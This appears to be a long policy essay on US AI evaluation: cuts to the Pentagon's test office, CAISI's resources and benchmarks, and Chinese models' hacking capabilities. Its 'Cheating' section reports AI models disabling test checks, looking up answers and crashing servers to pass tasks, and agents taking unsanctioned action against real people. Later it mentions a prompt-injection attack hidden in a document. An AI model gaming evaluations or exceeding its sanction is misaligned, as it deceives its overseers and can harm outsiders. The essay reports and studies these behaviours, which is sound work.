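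The dispute shows two problems with relying on a buyer to evaluate models. The first is that the buyer may lose access, as some NSA staff lost access to Mythos 5 in June. Those staff were users, so the agency's evaluators may have kept their access, but an agency that gets models for both use and testing from the same company can lose both in one dispute. CAISI had no terms of military use to negotiate, and it was apparently still testing Anthropic's newest models that month.

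Assessments are also hard to interpret when the same office buys and evaluates a model. The office can use a bad assessment to put pressure on a supplier, or a good one to defend a purchase it has already made, and outsiders can't tell how much of the assessment is about the model. In this case, the "supply-chain risk" label followed a disagreement about a contract, though it sounds like a technical finding, perhaps that someone had tampered with the model.

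### How Congress protected the operational test office

Congress knew this second problem from ordinary weapons. During operational tests in the 1980s, the Army's Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun mistook a latrine's exhaust fans for enemy aircraft and fired at them (Jones 2025, *After DOT&E*). The Army had rushed it into production after inadequate developmental testing. The Pentagon canceled the gun shortly after the new operational test office judged it ineffective.

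The law protects the director from several kinds of pressure. The president must choose the director for fitness alone, without regard to party, and the Senate must confirm the choice. The president can remove the director, but must tell both houses of Congress why. The director can give views directly to the secretary of defense without anyone else's approval, and the director and staff are independent of every official responsible for buying equipment. The director must submit the annual report and answer Congress's requests for information. An early version of the law required the director's reports on individual weapons to reach Congress with "precisely the same content" as the secretary's copy, so that nobody could tone them down.

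Even the ban on running developmental tests helps keep the office independent. Engineers who spend years helping to fix a design may become attached to it. Because the director can only advise the officials in charge of developmental testing, the office does not end up evaluating its own fixes.

These rules protect the director's judgment better than they protect the office's resources. The law entitles the director to "sufficient professional staff" but sets no number, so the secretary can decide that 30 people are sufficient.

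### The cuts of May 2025

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorized civilian positions from 126 to 30, keep only one senior executive and end its contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). He also put Carroll Quade, previously the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, in charge.

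Accounts of the cut vary because they count different things. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 106 of the 126 positions were filled, so about 72% of the filled civilian jobs disappeared. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives a lower starting figure of 94 staff, 12 of them military, and a defense official called the cut "more than 50%," which would fit a target of 30 civilians and up to 15 military staff.

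The office later recovered a little, to 45 civilian positions in January 2026, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. The cyber assessment program fell from 10 positions to 5 and then returned to 9, but the land and expeditionary warfare unit fell from 19 to 4 and had only 5 in January. The department also abolished two directorates. One had handled emerging technologies, among other things, so the office may have lost some of the people best placed to think about testing AI.

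The officers who assess individual weapons told GAO that they had to take on more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They named electronic warfare as one area where the office lacked knowledge. They also lost the backing of senior civilian deputies, whose rank was roughly equal to a two-star general's. Without that backing, a general can more easily ignore a mid-level official who reports that a favored weapon doesn't work.

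Losing the contractors also made the office's right to records less useful. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center, had managed the office's raw test data. When the institute's contract stopped, officers lost access to the central collection for about two months, just as they were taking over their former colleagues' programs. The department also reduced the office's secure workspace, which made it harder to oversee classified programs.

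The number of weapons programs under the office's oversight also fell. GAO gives 265 programs for fiscal year 2024 and 173 for 2025, after four years in which the list had stayed between 237 and 266. Some accounts give 152 instead, probably for a different date, since programs join and leave the list as testing proceeds. Defense News reports that some programs left because they had finished testing, merged or been canceled, and others because the office decided it no longer needed to watch them. The cuts may therefore explain only part of the drop. Even with the shorter list, programs per authorized civilian position rose from about two before the order to almost four with 45 positions.

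Many newer programs were missing from the list, which as of February 2026 included only 15 of about 110 efforts using the "middle tier of acquisition," a faster route for prototypes and rapid fielding. Congress had provided $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand oversight of these programs. The office's staff worried that the services could use the fast route to avoid tests that the law requires for major programs. AI tools could be missed in the same way. The director would have to decide to add a subscription to a commercial model unless it belonged to a larger program already on the list.

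GAO concluded that the reorganization had reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The evidence for this is strong because the position counts and the interruption in data come from records, though the officers' warnings come from people whose colleagues had just lost their jobs. The evidence of harm to troops is weaker. Staff warned of a higher risk that weapons would arrive with undocumented faults, but Defense News points out that the audit did not identify any that had. A year is a short time to find one, especially with fewer people looking.

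### The Pentagon's case

In his order, Hegseth blamed "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" for slowing weapons delivery and projected savings of more than $300 million a year. He made the tradeoff explicit in a November 2025 speech on weapons buying, quoted by Defense News: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The reasoning is that waiting for a weapon endangers troops more than getting an imperfect one.

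Jones, of the Energetics Technology Center, makes a fuller case for treating the order as an opportunity. Over four decades, the office had taken on work beyond its core legal duties, including joint test programs and computer models of weapons effects. Program managers described its process as a "black box" that could lead to demands for new tests late in development. Jones argues that an institution built around formal plans and large, infrequent tests adapts badly to software, but does not think the office's technical work was poor. The National Academies committee made a similar criticism of how the Air Force's two-phase process handles AI.

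The department buys weapons slowly. In June 2025, GAO found that the department's major weapons programs expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, up from 10 years in 2019. Program offices often say they can't go faster because of problems found in testing. But when a test finds a fault that delays a program, skipping the test would have kept the program on schedule and left the fault in the weapon.

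The best evidence suggests that the office's demands did not cause much of the delay. A 2015 GAO study, which Jones cites in a footnote, found that significant disputes between the office and program managers had affected fewer than 10% of programs from 2010 to 2014, usually with modest effects on cost and schedule. In the few serious cases, which included the F-35 fighter, GAO thought the office's concerns were valid. The office may have become more of an obstacle since then, but the department has not published evidence that it has.

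The department has not shown how it arrived at the savings either. In August 2026, members of the House and Senate armed services committees wrote to Hegseth that, as of May, the department had still not justified the reorganization. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), asks for the studies behind the $300 million savings figure. In the defense act of December 2025, Congress had already required the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. The department missed a separate 60-day deadline for telling Congress how the cuts had affected testing.

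Hegseth and Jones make a good case for changing how the department tests software, but a weak one for doing it with a quarter of the staff. Jones recommends continuous testing, which requires examining new data every time a system changes. Automation may help, but people still have to decide whether the data are good enough and what they mean for troops.

### A small center with no permanent director

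The NIST center has none of the test office's legal protection. Its mandate is a policy of the commerce secretary, who could change it at any time. A June bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish the center in law within NIST and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

Published figures for the center's budget differ. The Associated Press reported the annual appropriation, which is $10 million. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the total for fiscal 2026 at about $15 million because it adds half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. This also explains why Transformer says Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times the center's funding, while the Associated Press says about eight times. Both ratios imply British funding of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

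The president's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $27 million for the center. IFP estimates that the center would need at least $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan. IFP is not neutral, since it wants a larger center. But the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has also told lawmakers that the center would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Much of the money would pay for staff. IFP assumes a typical technical salary of about $195,000, at the top of the ordinary federal scale, and says that senior researchers would need more.

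The center does have good staff. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, formerly led OpenAI's work on aligning language models. But Transformer notes that OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This is weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's work, because CAISI may have reported its findings privately. But it suggests that the British institute has been able to do more work, or at least to get credit for it.

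In 2026 the center also lost two directors in about three months. Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, lasted four days in April. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the Commerce Department's account that officials chose someone else while Burns was still being onboarded. According to Transformer, the White House stepped in to remove him, partly out of antipathy toward Anthropic. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that Burns was asked to resign. The department's account doesn't explain why it changed its mind so late. If the reason was hostility to Anthropic, the Pentagon's dispute with that supplier helped decide who would run the civilian evaluator.

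Chris Fall, who replaced Burns and had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, resigned in July. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. Representative Ro Khanna, in a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), said that press reports indicated the White House had ousted both Fall and Burns. The evidence that Fall was ousted is much thinner than the evidence for Burns. By November there was still no permanent director, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was doing both jobs.

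The White House was by then closely involved in running the center. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that about six months before October, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to co-manage it. The three officials due to move to the White House would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official gave poor coordination with Commerce as the reason.

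Critics told ABC News that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others thought that closeness to the president could bring the center more money and attention. Both could happen. Transformer's account of the June export order suggests that technical evaluators have little effect without access to the decision-makers. Kratsios and Cairncross could give the center's evaluators that access, but they could also give them reasons to keep an awkward result quiet. No public report has yet identified a finding that the White House changed.

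The operational test office's experience suggests that a law would not have protected the NIST center from a hostile secretary. But legal duties made the damage at the Pentagon easier to see. Congress ordered an audit, and auditors counted the positions unit by unit. By contrast, most of what is known about the White House's role at the NIST center comes from unnamed officials talking to reporters.

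### What happened when NIST relied on the NSA

NIST has worked with the NSA for decades on cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and payments. The law makes NIST responsible for civilian standards and requires it to consult the NSA, which employs far more cryptographers. In 2006 NIST published a standard containing a random number generator called Dual_EC, which the NSA had promoted. Computers use such generators to create secret keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys and read the messages they protect.

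Dual_EC relies on an elliptic curve, which for this purpose is a set of points with a rule for adding two of them to get a third. Adding s copies of a point P together gives sP. A computer can compute sP quickly even when s is enormous, but on a well-chosen curve there is no known practical way to find s from P and sP.

The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, and a secret number s. At each step it does the following:

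1. It calculates sP and takes that point's horizontal coordinate as the new secret number, t.
2. It calculates tQ and outputs most of that point's horizontal coordinate.

Whoever chose the points may know a number d for which P = dQ. An attacker with d can recover tQ from the output by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the missing digits. Multiplying by d gives d(tQ) = t(dQ) = tP. The horizontal coordinate of tP is the generator's next secret number, so the attacker can predict all later output.

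The NSA had supplied P and Q without explaining where they came from. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, pointed out the possible trapdoor in 2007, but NIST kept the generator, Dual_EC, in the standard. In September 2013 newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. NIST then advised people to stop using Dual_EC and removed it from its recommendations in 2014. Nobody has published d, so there is no final proof that the NSA had it, though most cryptographers now suspect it did.

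NIST's outside advisory committee reviewed the affair in 2014 with the help of a panel of experts. It concluded that NIST had deferred too much to the NSA and should hire more cryptographers. The committee said NIST could keep asking for the NSA's advice but had to be able to assess that advice and reject it when necessary.

NIST had published the two points without establishing where they came from. Its staff needed the NSA's expertise and had too little of their own to check the work. The NIST center is in a similar position with the classified cyber tests for AI, and its budget is far smaller than that of the agency it would have to check.

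Secrecy makes flaws in AI evaluations harder to find. Shumow and Ferguson could find the flaw in Dual_EC because NIST had published the algorithm. If the NSA's classified benchmark has a badly designed task or a threshold in the wrong place, only people with security clearances will be able to find it.

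## Measuring capabilities with benchmarks

NIST's work with security agencies on testing AI went better than its work on Dual_EC. In the 1980s the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research, wanted computers to recognize speech. One of its test sets consisted of spoken questions about naval ships, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. NIST scored every developer's system by word error rate, which is the number of words the system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number the speaker said. If a speaker says 100 words and the system gets five wrong, misses three and adds two, its error rate is 10%.

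A defense agency can choose the task for an evaluation while a civilian laboratory measures performance. In the 1990s, a Defense Department counterdrug office paid for FERET, a program that collected more than 14,000 photographs for testing face recognition. NIST's current face recognition tests grew out of FERET. NIST dates its first evaluations of this kind to the late 1960s, when it tested automated fingerprint identification.

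In tests of speech and face recognition, everyone agreed that the correct answer was what the speaker had said or who was in the photograph. Nobody has an equally clear definition of skill at hacking.

### From a capability to a score

CAISI wrote in a post on its research questions that many evaluations of AI "do not precisely articulate what has been measured." Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows the center's own procedure most clearly. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and CAISI wanted to know, among other things, how much it could help a hacker.

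That question is too vague to score, so the evaluators picked two benchmarks with narrower tasks. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, then builds the most powerful attack it can. For each flaw it can earn 16 flags, awarded for results that range from crashing the program to running any code the attacker supplies. The other benchmark, CTF-Archive, contains 285 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

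These tasks leave out much of what hackers do. The patch shows where the flaw is, so ExploitBench can't measure how well the model finds new ones. Neither benchmark tests whether an attacker could move through a company's network unnoticed.

The evaluators then had to decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full capability through prompts, tools and repeated attempts. CAISI used Z.ai's recommended settings and maximum reasoning. It tested the American comparison models without the filters that their developers add to block dangerous requests, but left in place the refusals that developers train into the models.

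In most of the tests that required tools, every model used the same simple agent program and had a fixed budget of tokens, the words and word fragments that models read and write. On CTF-Archive the budget was 1 million "weighted" tokens. Tokens that the model writes count in full. Everything it reads, including its own history at each step, counts at 2%, and new text counts at a further 23%. A model that writes 300,000 tokens and reads 20 million, of which 1 million are new, has used 930,000 weighted tokens.

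CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on servers it controlled, which kept the test questions from Z.ai. It used a compressed version because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its customers. A setup mistake could have made the model look worse than it was, so the evaluators first checked that they could reproduce two of Z.ai's published scores.

The table gives some of the results as percentages, with standard errors. PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and OTIS AIME contains high-school competition mathematics problems.

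| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | No score | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
| CTF-Archive | 32 (estimated) | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| PortBench | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 90.4 ± 2.1 | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 92.9 ± 1.8 |
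| OTIS AIME 2025 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 98.6 ± 0.8 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 99.5 ± 0.5 |

### What the margin of error covers

Evaluators often report a standard error without saying which of two kinds of accuracy it applies to. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes the two. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the whole population of similar questions from which the test questions are sampled.

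Suppose a model gets 60% on a test of 200 questions. Each answer is right or wrong, so the variance of the score on a single question is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. Part of this, say 0.16, comes from differences between questions, since some are easier for the model than others. The other 0.08 comes from differences between attempts, since the model may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time.

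If the evaluators run the whole test *r* times, the inconsistency averages out, but the questions are still the same 200. The standard errors are:

- for new questions of the same kind, √[(0.16 + 0.08/*r*) / 200]
- for these 200 questions only, √[(0.08/*r*) / 200]

Multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95% margins, in percentage points:

| | One run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| New questions of the same kind | ± 6.8 | ± 5.7 |
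| These 200 questions | ± 3.9 | ± 1.2 |

Ten runs cost ten times as much as one and barely improve the estimate for new questions. No number of runs would bring that margin below 5.5 points, and halving it would take about four times as many questions. A margin of ± 1.2 is correct for a claim about the 200 questions, but readers usually want to know about the skill being tested, and the margin for that is almost five times as wide. A clear difference between two models on a benchmark is therefore not always good evidence that one is better at that kind of task.

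Keller and colleagues also recommend a generalized linear mixed model, a standard method in other fields that few AI evaluators use. It jointly estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty. It can give narrower margins of error, but it requires extra assumptions, mainly about how the difficulties vary. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, describes a trial of the method on 22 models and three public benchmarks. The models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid, but their answers to the logic questions were more likely to change from one run to the next.

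A military buyer would care about a model's reliability as well as its accuracy, while an attacker who can simply try again has less reason to care about reliability. Researchers at Princeton University tested 14 frontier models in more than 500 benchmark runs, using 12 measures of reliability. In their comments on an earlier NIST draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, they asked NIST to treat reliability as an objective in its own right because accuracy alone is not enough.

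Benchmark writers pick questions that are hard, clear and easy to score, and real work is often none of these. No formula can correct for this non-random selection. The wider margin of error accounts for chance in drawing questions from a population like the test, but not for the possibility that this population doesn't represent real work.

The standard errors in CAISI's table seem to mix the two kinds. The 2.9 for CTF-Archive is what the usual formula gives for 285 independent challenges, so it applies to new challenges of the same sort. The 0.9 for ExploitBench is surprisingly small for a test with only 41 flaws. CAISI does not give its formula, but treating every flag in three runs as a separate observation reproduces the errors for all four models. The flags are not independent, because a model that can't crash the program is unlikely to take it over. If all 16 flags for a flaw were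 always captured or missed together, the standard error for new flaws would be about 6 points. The true figure is between 0.9 and 6. GLM-5.2 is far enough behind Mythos Preview that this doesn't matter, but it would matter for a gap of 5 or 10 points.

### The Chinese models, 2025 and 2026

CAISI published its first big comparison in September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model also cost 35% less on average for similar performance. CAISI also tested for security and propaganda, and the DeepSeek models' responses contained four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models' responses.

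In May 2026 CAISI published its evaluation of a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on nine benchmarks in five subjects. CAISI (2026) used item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, to combine the scores. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The model's chance of success on a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is one-half. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

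CAISI rates models on a scale similar to chess ratings, where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a 460-point gap that multiplies the odds by about 14. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI also estimated that DeepSeek was about eight months behind, because its model performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

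GLM-5.2, released in June, was closer to the leading American models. CAISI judged it about as capable overall as a six-month-old American model, and about as capable at cyber tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months old. It was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, but only for about a month.

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16. The British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested it together within a week, before anyone could download it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never reached the highest level of attack, running arbitrary code, on any of the 41 flaws tested, while the best models reached it on an average of 20.

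The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, so it is capable of doing so, but its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The simulated network has no defenders, and its designers deliberately built a route through it. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access.

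Z.ai released the next model, GLM-5.3, on August 14. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that a CAISI assessment published on September 17 found it to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and reached a similar view in their own tests. KrASIA reported that Z.ai claimed a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench for GLM-5.3, compared with 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Z.ai's figure would be more than twice what CAISI had measured for GLM-5.2, though the two setups may differ.

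Two other evaluators also found GLM-5.3 to be strong. Japan's AI Safety Institute rated it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security firm Irregular reported that the model completed three of 13 multistage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). A rival, a foreign government and a private firm are unlikely to have all made the same mistake.

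### Are the comparisons fair?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick responded to the 2025 results by saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. A reader might suspect that the center had designed its tests to please him, and some of its reporting did help his case. For example, the announcement said that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to obey malicious instructions hidden in their data. That ratio could mean 60% against 5%, or 1.2% against 0.1%. The propaganda test counted only one government's narratives, so it could not reveal any other slant.

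The later evaluations are good evidence against the suspicion of bias. In 2026 CAISI reported in its key findings that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than a comparable American model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks, the opposite of its 2025 result on cost. The comparison was narrow, because it used only one American model and counted the cost only of tasks that both models solved.

CAISI's choice of benchmarks is harder to assess. According to DeepSeek's own results, its model was about as good as American models released two months earlier, not eight. On the science and mathematics tests in CAISI's suite, the model matched Opus 4.6 or came within a point of it, so someone who wants a mathematics tutor could reasonably call the two equal. It scored lower than Opus 4.6 on PortBench (44% to 60%), an abstract reasoning test (46% to 63%) and CTF-Archive (32% to 46%).

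CAISI says it committed to its benchmark suite in advance. That rules out picking the tests on which DeepSeek did badly, but it doesn't show that five equally weighted subjects are the right definition of capability. The eight-month lag is best read as an average over CAISI's chosen benchmarks.

Another problem with putting every model on one scale is that this form of item response theory assumes a stronger model is stronger on every task. But in the GLM-5.2 assessment, Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by more than 16 points on ExploitBench and did no better on CTF-Archive. Building browser attacks and solving hacking puzzles are evidently different skills. CAISI says it chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well, and CAISI fitted cyber tasks separately from the overall scale. Kimi K3's cyber rating came from ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error is wider than the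 others.

The fixed budgets may also put models that reason at great length at a disadvantage, by stopping them before they finish. A shared agent program may suit some models better than others. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software bugs, tend to be lower than other evaluators' because of its prompts, agent and budgets.

Testing models under identical conditions is the right way to rank them, since otherwise the top model might be the one whose testers worked hardest. It is less suitable for estimating danger, because an attacker will use whatever setup works best. CAISI could test each model twice, once under standard conditions and once with as much help as its staff can give, and publish the difference in scores. This would be expensive for a center of its size, and CAISI might have to test fewer models.

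The test setup may noticeably affect a model's score. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own assessment and 24% in its joint assessment with the British two weeks later. The difference is almost three times the published standard error, so a change in how the evaluators ran the test is a more likely explanation than chance.

### How benchmarks go wrong

#### Contamination

Test questions that end up in a model's training data can inflate its score. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI measured GLM-5.2 as significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, whose questions Z.ai could not have seen. The discrepancy doesn't prove that Z.ai trained on test questions. A developer may improve a model on the kinds of tasks in public tests without training on the test questions themselves, and PortBench might suit Anthropic's models.

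The AI Technology Evaluation, which NIST announced in July 2026, keeps its data private to avoid contamination. Researchers can contribute data and a task, and NIST tests leading models on them, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Developers can also submit models. The first three tasks all involve analyzing images, and Bennet reported that NIST will accept very few additional tests and models in the first of four phases. The program's method could be useful to the frontier center, but its tasks so far have little to do with weapons or hacking.

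Private test questions also become less secure with repeated use, because a company has a chance to record them each time evaluators send them to its servers. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers but accessed the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services.

#### Saturation

A test stops being useful for comparing models when they all do well. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, all five models scored at least 97% on OTIS AIME, which has only 30 problems. GPT-5.5 scored 100% with an error of zero, because the usual formula gives zero when there are no wrong answers. Its true accuracy is still uncertain, since a model that would fail about one such problem in ten has a 4% chance of getting 30 in a row right.

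When models score near the maximum on a benchmark, small details of the setup can affect scores more than real differences between the models do. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that told the model how to format its answers to the mathematics questions. Without that prompt, scores were 5% to 10% lower, which is more than the gap between the best and worst models on OTIS AIME.

Evaluators have to keep replacing their benchmarks, which makes it harder to track progress over time. If enough models are tested on both the old and new benchmarks, evaluators can use item response theory to put all the tasks on a single scale. CAISI still uses results from several retired benchmarks in this way.

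#### Cheating

Agents can also get the right answer by cheating. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in November 2025, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators implemented it. They used an AI tool to search the records of CAISI's past evaluations and found that some models had looked up the solutions to hacking challenges on the internet. On coding tasks, models had disabled the checks that would have revealed a failure, or fetched newer versions of the software in which the bug was already fixed.

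Models succeeded by cheating in 0.3% of runs on the hacking benchmark Cybench, 0.3% in total on SWE-Bench Verified, and 4.8% on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench. On CVE-Bench, the models crashed the target server by flooding it with traffic instead of exploiting a particular flaw, as the task required. All three figures are lower bounds because the search may have missed some cases.

An error of 4.8 points is larger than many of the standard errors in CAISI's reports, and more runs will not reduce it. It also skews comparisons between models because, as NIST points out in its background to the study, an evaluator who misses the cheating in effect penalizes the models that did the task as intended. NIST also describes an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made benchmark tasks impossible, so that a model could succeed only by cheating. Some leading models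 cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

Irregular encountered the same problem with GLM-5.3. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the model violated instructions in tests separate from the attack simulations.

Hamin and Edelman advise evaluators to read the records of each run, close loopholes and state the rules in the prompt. Cutting off the internet stops a model from looking up answers and protects outsiders. UK AISI has disclosed that during a routine cyber test, its AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. But cutting off the internet may also make a model look less dangerous than it is, because real attackers have access to it.

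### From the model's score to a person's

Benchmarks test a model by itself, but an evaluator worried that it will help an amateur make a weapon needs to know what the amateur can do with it. Scale AI's chemistry benchmark, DualChem, provides only part of that information. The company tested roughly 30 models on its 600 questions, FedScoop reported. Models typically got about half right, and the best got about 67%. Their assessments of how dangerous a question was often differed from experts', and they usually answered even questions they had identified as open to harmful use. Scale had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

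Scale's research lead said the company wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from a model. A question-and-answer benchmark can't measure that, because it doesn't involve a person attempting a task. A model's correct answer gives a novice no uplift if the novice could have found it in a textbook.

Measuring uplift directly requires an experiment with people. Evaluators randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the model, give everyone the same task and compare the results. In November 2026, NIST published draft practices for such studies, SP 2400-801. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about the difficulties of these studies. The remedies described in the paper include shared task libraries and a record of the exact version of everything the researchers used.

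Small samples are a serious obstacle. Suppose 40 novices work with a model and 40 without, and 30% of the first group succeed against 15% of the second. The success rate is twice as high with the model, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +33 percentage points, so the result is not statistically significant. A company might announce that the trial found no significant uplift, even though the data are compatible with a very large uplift.

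In 2025, in the best-known laboratory trial so far, the research group Active Site gave novices biology tasks and found that access to AI made no significant difference to whether they completed the core set. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments. A 2026 model gave the right advice. Many people had assumed that AI access didn't help because the novices lacked tacit knowledge, the skill that comes only from practice at the bench. If bad advice was part of the reason, the trial offers little reassurance about current models.

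Suitable control groups are also getting harder to find, since few people now work without AI. The research group METR tried to get around this in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) by giving software researchers eight hours to make an AI training program run faster, using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design is cheaper than a laboratory trial and easy to repeat when a new model appears, but it measures only the improvement over the older model. A weapons evaluator using it would still need an estimate of how much the older model had helped.

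## Testing a system in its military use

An operational test is a little like an uplift study, since people attempt a task with the system and testers measure how well they do. But in an operational test, the people are troops doing their normal jobs, the task is a military mission, and someone may play an enemy trying to stop them.

Suppose the Army wants a language model to help the headquarters of a division, a force of more than 10,000 soldiers. The staff read reports from units in the field, track fuel and ammunition, and write orders. The model would summarize the reports, answer questions about them, and draft orders for officers to correct.

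### What the testers have to decide

Operational evaluators have to judge whether a system is effective, suitable and survivable. They also judge the lethality of weapons, which doesn't apply here. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the operational test office, applies these criteria to the unit equipped with the system. Testers therefore have to define the unit's mission and typical users before deciding what to measure.

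A system is effective if the unit using it can accomplish its mission in the conditions expected in combat. The headquarters' mission might be to issue a workable order early enough for the battalions to prepare. A model that writes excellent summaries would be ineffective if checking its work took officers as much time as it saved them. Testers could measure how long each order takes and how many mistakes reach the battalions, and ask experienced officers from outside the headquarters whether the plan would have worked.

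A system is suitable if troops can keep it running and use it safely day after day. For the language model, suitability depends on how often the service is down, how much training a new officer needs, and whether it works over the connection a headquarters has after moving into a forest. It also depends on workload, because an assistant that produces 40 pages of analysis an hour may leave a tired staff worse off.

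A system is survivable if it and its users can withstand attack and still do the job. An enemy could jam the headquarters' connection or break into the server. They could also hide an instruction in a document they expect the Americans to capture, telling the model to leave a certain tank unit out of its summary.

### Writing the test plan

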